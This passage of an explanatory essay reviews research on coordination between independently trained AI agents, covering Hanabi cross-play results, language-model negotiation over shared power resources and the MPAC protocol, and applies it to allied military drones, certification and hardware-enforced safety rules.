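Other-play requires engineers to know the task's symmetries, which may be hard to list for a battlefield. Forkel and colleagues tried a simpler method, which gives a program a bonus during training for varying its choices and so discourages it from committing to an arbitrary signal. After training, the program always takes the action it rates most highly. They proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every program to the same strategy wherever it starts.

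The table shows their average Hanabi scores for programs that used the same type of neural network.

| Players | Bonus for variety | With own training partners | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | Large | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 5 | Small | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Large | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network raised the last figure to 23.59. Two-player Hanabi between unfamiliar partners is therefore close to solved, provided the partners were trained the same way. Five-player teams of unfamiliar partners still scored almost nothing with a small bonus.

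The method failed in another cooperative game, Yokai, where the gap between play with partners and play with strangers closed only when the bonus was so large that the programs could no longer learn to play well. A large bonus can also make programs too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a player loses 8 points for showing its partner a picture, and the partner earns 10 for naming the animal in it. Showing the picture therefore gains the pair 2 points if the partner answers correctly, while giving up gains 1. The programs learned to give up because the partner's answers during training were too random to make up for the 8 points lost.

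Most earlier studies had run the same code from different random starting points, but rival firms would each write their own. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, August 2026) tested a situation closer to that one. The team built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and discarded 11 whose programs played badly even with their own partners. Programs from the remaining 11 versions averaged 4.89 points in Yokai with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from a different one.

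This result is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, so the test did not include two firms interpreting the same instructions differently. It also covered only one game and one method.

Designers still need a common standard despite these results. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method independent designers should agree on, and give driverless cars from several firms as an example. An armed force could likewise require its suppliers to train their software in the same way, without specifying how the machines should behave. The suppliers would also have to agree on what counts as success. If one firm penalised fuel use more heavily than another during training, the two firms would be training their drones for different goals.

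### Partners that trained differently

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement, even on how to train. A typical example is a robot that joins a robot football team and has to learn what its teammates do while playing with them. This is closer to the situation of a drone sent out with whatever other machines are available.

One approach is to train a program with many varied partners. In a version called Fictitious Co-Play, engineers train several programs separately through self-play and save copies of each at several stages of training, so that the collection includes weak players as well as strong ones. They then freeze the copies and train a new program with partners drawn from the collection. Since no single private convention works with all of them, the new program should learn to adapt to different partners.

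*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Hanabi. The training partners were 36 programs, each saved at four stages, which gave 144 partners in total. The test partners were different programs that had learned from more than 100,000 games between people. Three mistakes reduced the score to zero in this test. The table shows some of the two-player results.

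| Method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |

In three-player games, other-play programs scored an average of 23.98 with the partners they trained with, 17.36 with unfamiliar programs trained the same way, and 12.18 in teams that included a different kind of program. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) had already shown that other-play's performance depends on how the partner was trained. Off-belief learning first trains a program to play without conventions and then adds them in stages.

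Training with varied partners may have helped less than expected because none of them showed the right behaviour. In the lever game, programs trained by self-play would each choose one of the nine levers that are worth 1 point, so a program trained with them would never encounter a partner that chose the tenth. But Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one program with Fictitious Co-Play, so a different set of partners might have worked better.

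If makers supplied copies of their software for shared simulations, other systems might also train with those copies. The software would then be familiar to them, at least until its maker updated it.

DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored 5.43 without an explanation of the human conventions and 9.91 with one. In three-player games it did better than the other methods tested, which did not include off-belief learning. The model dates from early 2025 and played only 100 games in each test, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do in late 2026.

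Games are also more forgiving than flying. Hanabi players take turns, every hint arrives, and nobody runs out of fuel while thinking.

### Language models that negotiate

With language models, software can also deal with an unfamiliar partner by discussing the problem. This is more like the radio call between the two ships than a learned signal is, because the software could describe a situation nobody had programmed a message for.

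*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, April 2026) compared three ways of settling a dispute between language models. The study used a simulated electricity network in which two programs controlled the same diesel generators and batteries. One program's objective was to cut costs, which meant running the generators and discharging the batteries. The other's was to keep reserves for an emergency, which meant leaving the generators off and charging the batteries. A language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, represented each program and did not have to reveal its objective to the other side.

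In direct negotiation, the two models exchanged offers. In mediation, a third model collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The fixed procedure replaced the mediator with a formula, but the two models still chose their own proposals. It calculated a weighted average, giving each side the weight

w = (distance of its first proposal from the last compromise) / (distance of its current proposal from the last compromise).

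A side that started 10 units from the compromise and moved to within 5 would therefore get a weight of 2. This rewards flexibility but may also reward exaggeration, because a side that started 20 units away and moved to the same position would get a weight of 4. If rival makers' drones used such a formula, each maker would have a reason to program extreme opening demands.

The researchers ran 20 trials of the same hour of the day. They scored each side's outcome from 0 (its worst possible) to 1 (its best).

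| Method | Cost program | Reserve program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods did better than splitting the difference. Direct negotiation reached efficient outcomes, in which neither side could gain without the other losing, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues report that more structure made the results steadier and fairer but less efficient. The claim about fairness depends on the spread of individual trials, because the average gap between the two sides did not shrink with more structure. It was 0.07 under both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 under mediation.

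In the trials the paper describes in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure had produced no agreement after ten rounds, because one side still wanted to charge the batteries and the other to discharge them. The formula's last average then became the decision. Drones would need a similar default, including for when a radio link fails partway through, such as in round three.

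### Announcing intentions first

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for software agents that work for different people or organisations. An agent first announces what it intends to do and which shared resources it will use. A central coordinator compares the announcements and reports any overlap before work begins. The agents can then accept or dispute each other's positions, and refer any dispute they cannot settle to an arbiter. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource so that no agent can change it.

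A human must always be able to overrule the software in designated types of dispute. The arbiter can still be software, and in one demonstration it was a third language model.

In another demonstration, one agent planned to fix a security fault in two files that a second agent planned to reorganise. The coordinator detected the overlap and asked each agent for its position, and both proposed making the security fix first. When the second agent then submitted changes based on the old files, the coordinator rejected them and the agent redid its work on the new version. A similar check could detect when a drone's plan relies on an outdated map.

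In a single run, MPAC cut the time three agents took to review a piece of software from 132 seconds to 27. The agents worked in parallel under MPAC but one after another in the comparison, so better handling of disputes does not account for all of the improvement.

Poudel and colleagues simulated a power network, and the MPAC demonstrations involved tasks such as editing software and planning a family holiday, so neither study tested a military system. Both also assumed that messages arrive. If an MPAC agent loses contact with the coordinator, it must stop changing anything shared. This is safe when agents are editing a file, but an aircraft in shared airspace has to keep moving.

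### One goal or several

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in 2025. The report defines "miscoordination" as a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and "conflict" as a failure that arises because agents have different goals. Hanabi tests only for miscoordination, because all players receive the same score.

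Military systems on the same side mostly face miscoordination. The boats that collided off California had no conflicting goals, and the two munitions that classify a vehicle differently both serve a commander who wants to hit enemies and spare friends. Preventing these problems required compatible behaviour or better evidence rather than better negotiators.

But designers can give systems within one force different goals. In the power study, two programs serving the same network conflicted because engineers had given them different objectives. Similarly, one drone's software might put saving fuel first while another's puts finishing the survey first. A shared commander can settle this by deciding how much fuel the survey may use.

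Allies may have no shared commander with that authority. Qian and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of principals, the people or organisations that agents answer to. When all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can decide. When they answer to several, they need an agreement between their principals or an arbiter that all of them accept. Two allied drones could negotiate which of them searches a valley, but they should not be able to negotiate away a government's requirement that a person approve each attack.

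### Delay, unpredictability and certification

Learned cooperation and negotiation might handle a case nobody wrote a rule for, such as the fishing boats that blocked the give-way ship's turn. Fixed rules cannot, and auctions can do so only if somebody has already defined how to score the task.

Negotiation takes time, though. If two drones each took two seconds to reply, five rounds would take 20 seconds, but two small drones flying head-on may have only five seconds before they meet.

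The outcome of direct negotiation is also hard to predict, since results varied in the power study even though every trial began with the same dispute. Two models might agree on something worse than the rule they started with, as crews did in the "VHF assisted" collisions.

Certification is harder still, because testers can only sample how a learned convention behaves, whereas they can read a tie-break rule. Average scores may also hide serious failures. In Dizdarević and colleagues' test, other-play scored 19 or more in at least half its games but averaged only 13.91, so the worse half must have averaged less than 9. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) tested each agent with 40 unfamiliar partners. Even a drone that succeeded with all 40 could, at the 95 per cent confidence level, still fail with about 7 per cent of similar partners. Testers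 would have to repeat the work after each software update, as they do when checking combinations of machines.

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) argues that coordination through ordinary software has unpredictable delays and makes it hard to prove that safety limits always hold. It proposes leaving the reasoning in software but putting selected coordination rules on a programmable chip. The chip would receive a short summary of each proposed action, including who sent it, when it expires and how confident the sender is. It would block any action that came too late or lacked a required approval. Separate circuits close to the motors would enforce physical limits. The paper describes a concept and reports no prototype or measurements.

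This division of work seems more promising than letting models negotiate without limits, because testers could certify the chip's rules even if they could not predict every proposal. In the harbour example, drone 3's software could recognise people in the water and offer to leave the entrance, and another drone could agree to take over the watch. The chip could check that the agreement was recent and that any required approval had arrived. But if the second drone did not answer, these checks could not establish whether the rescue was worth leaving the entrance unwatched.
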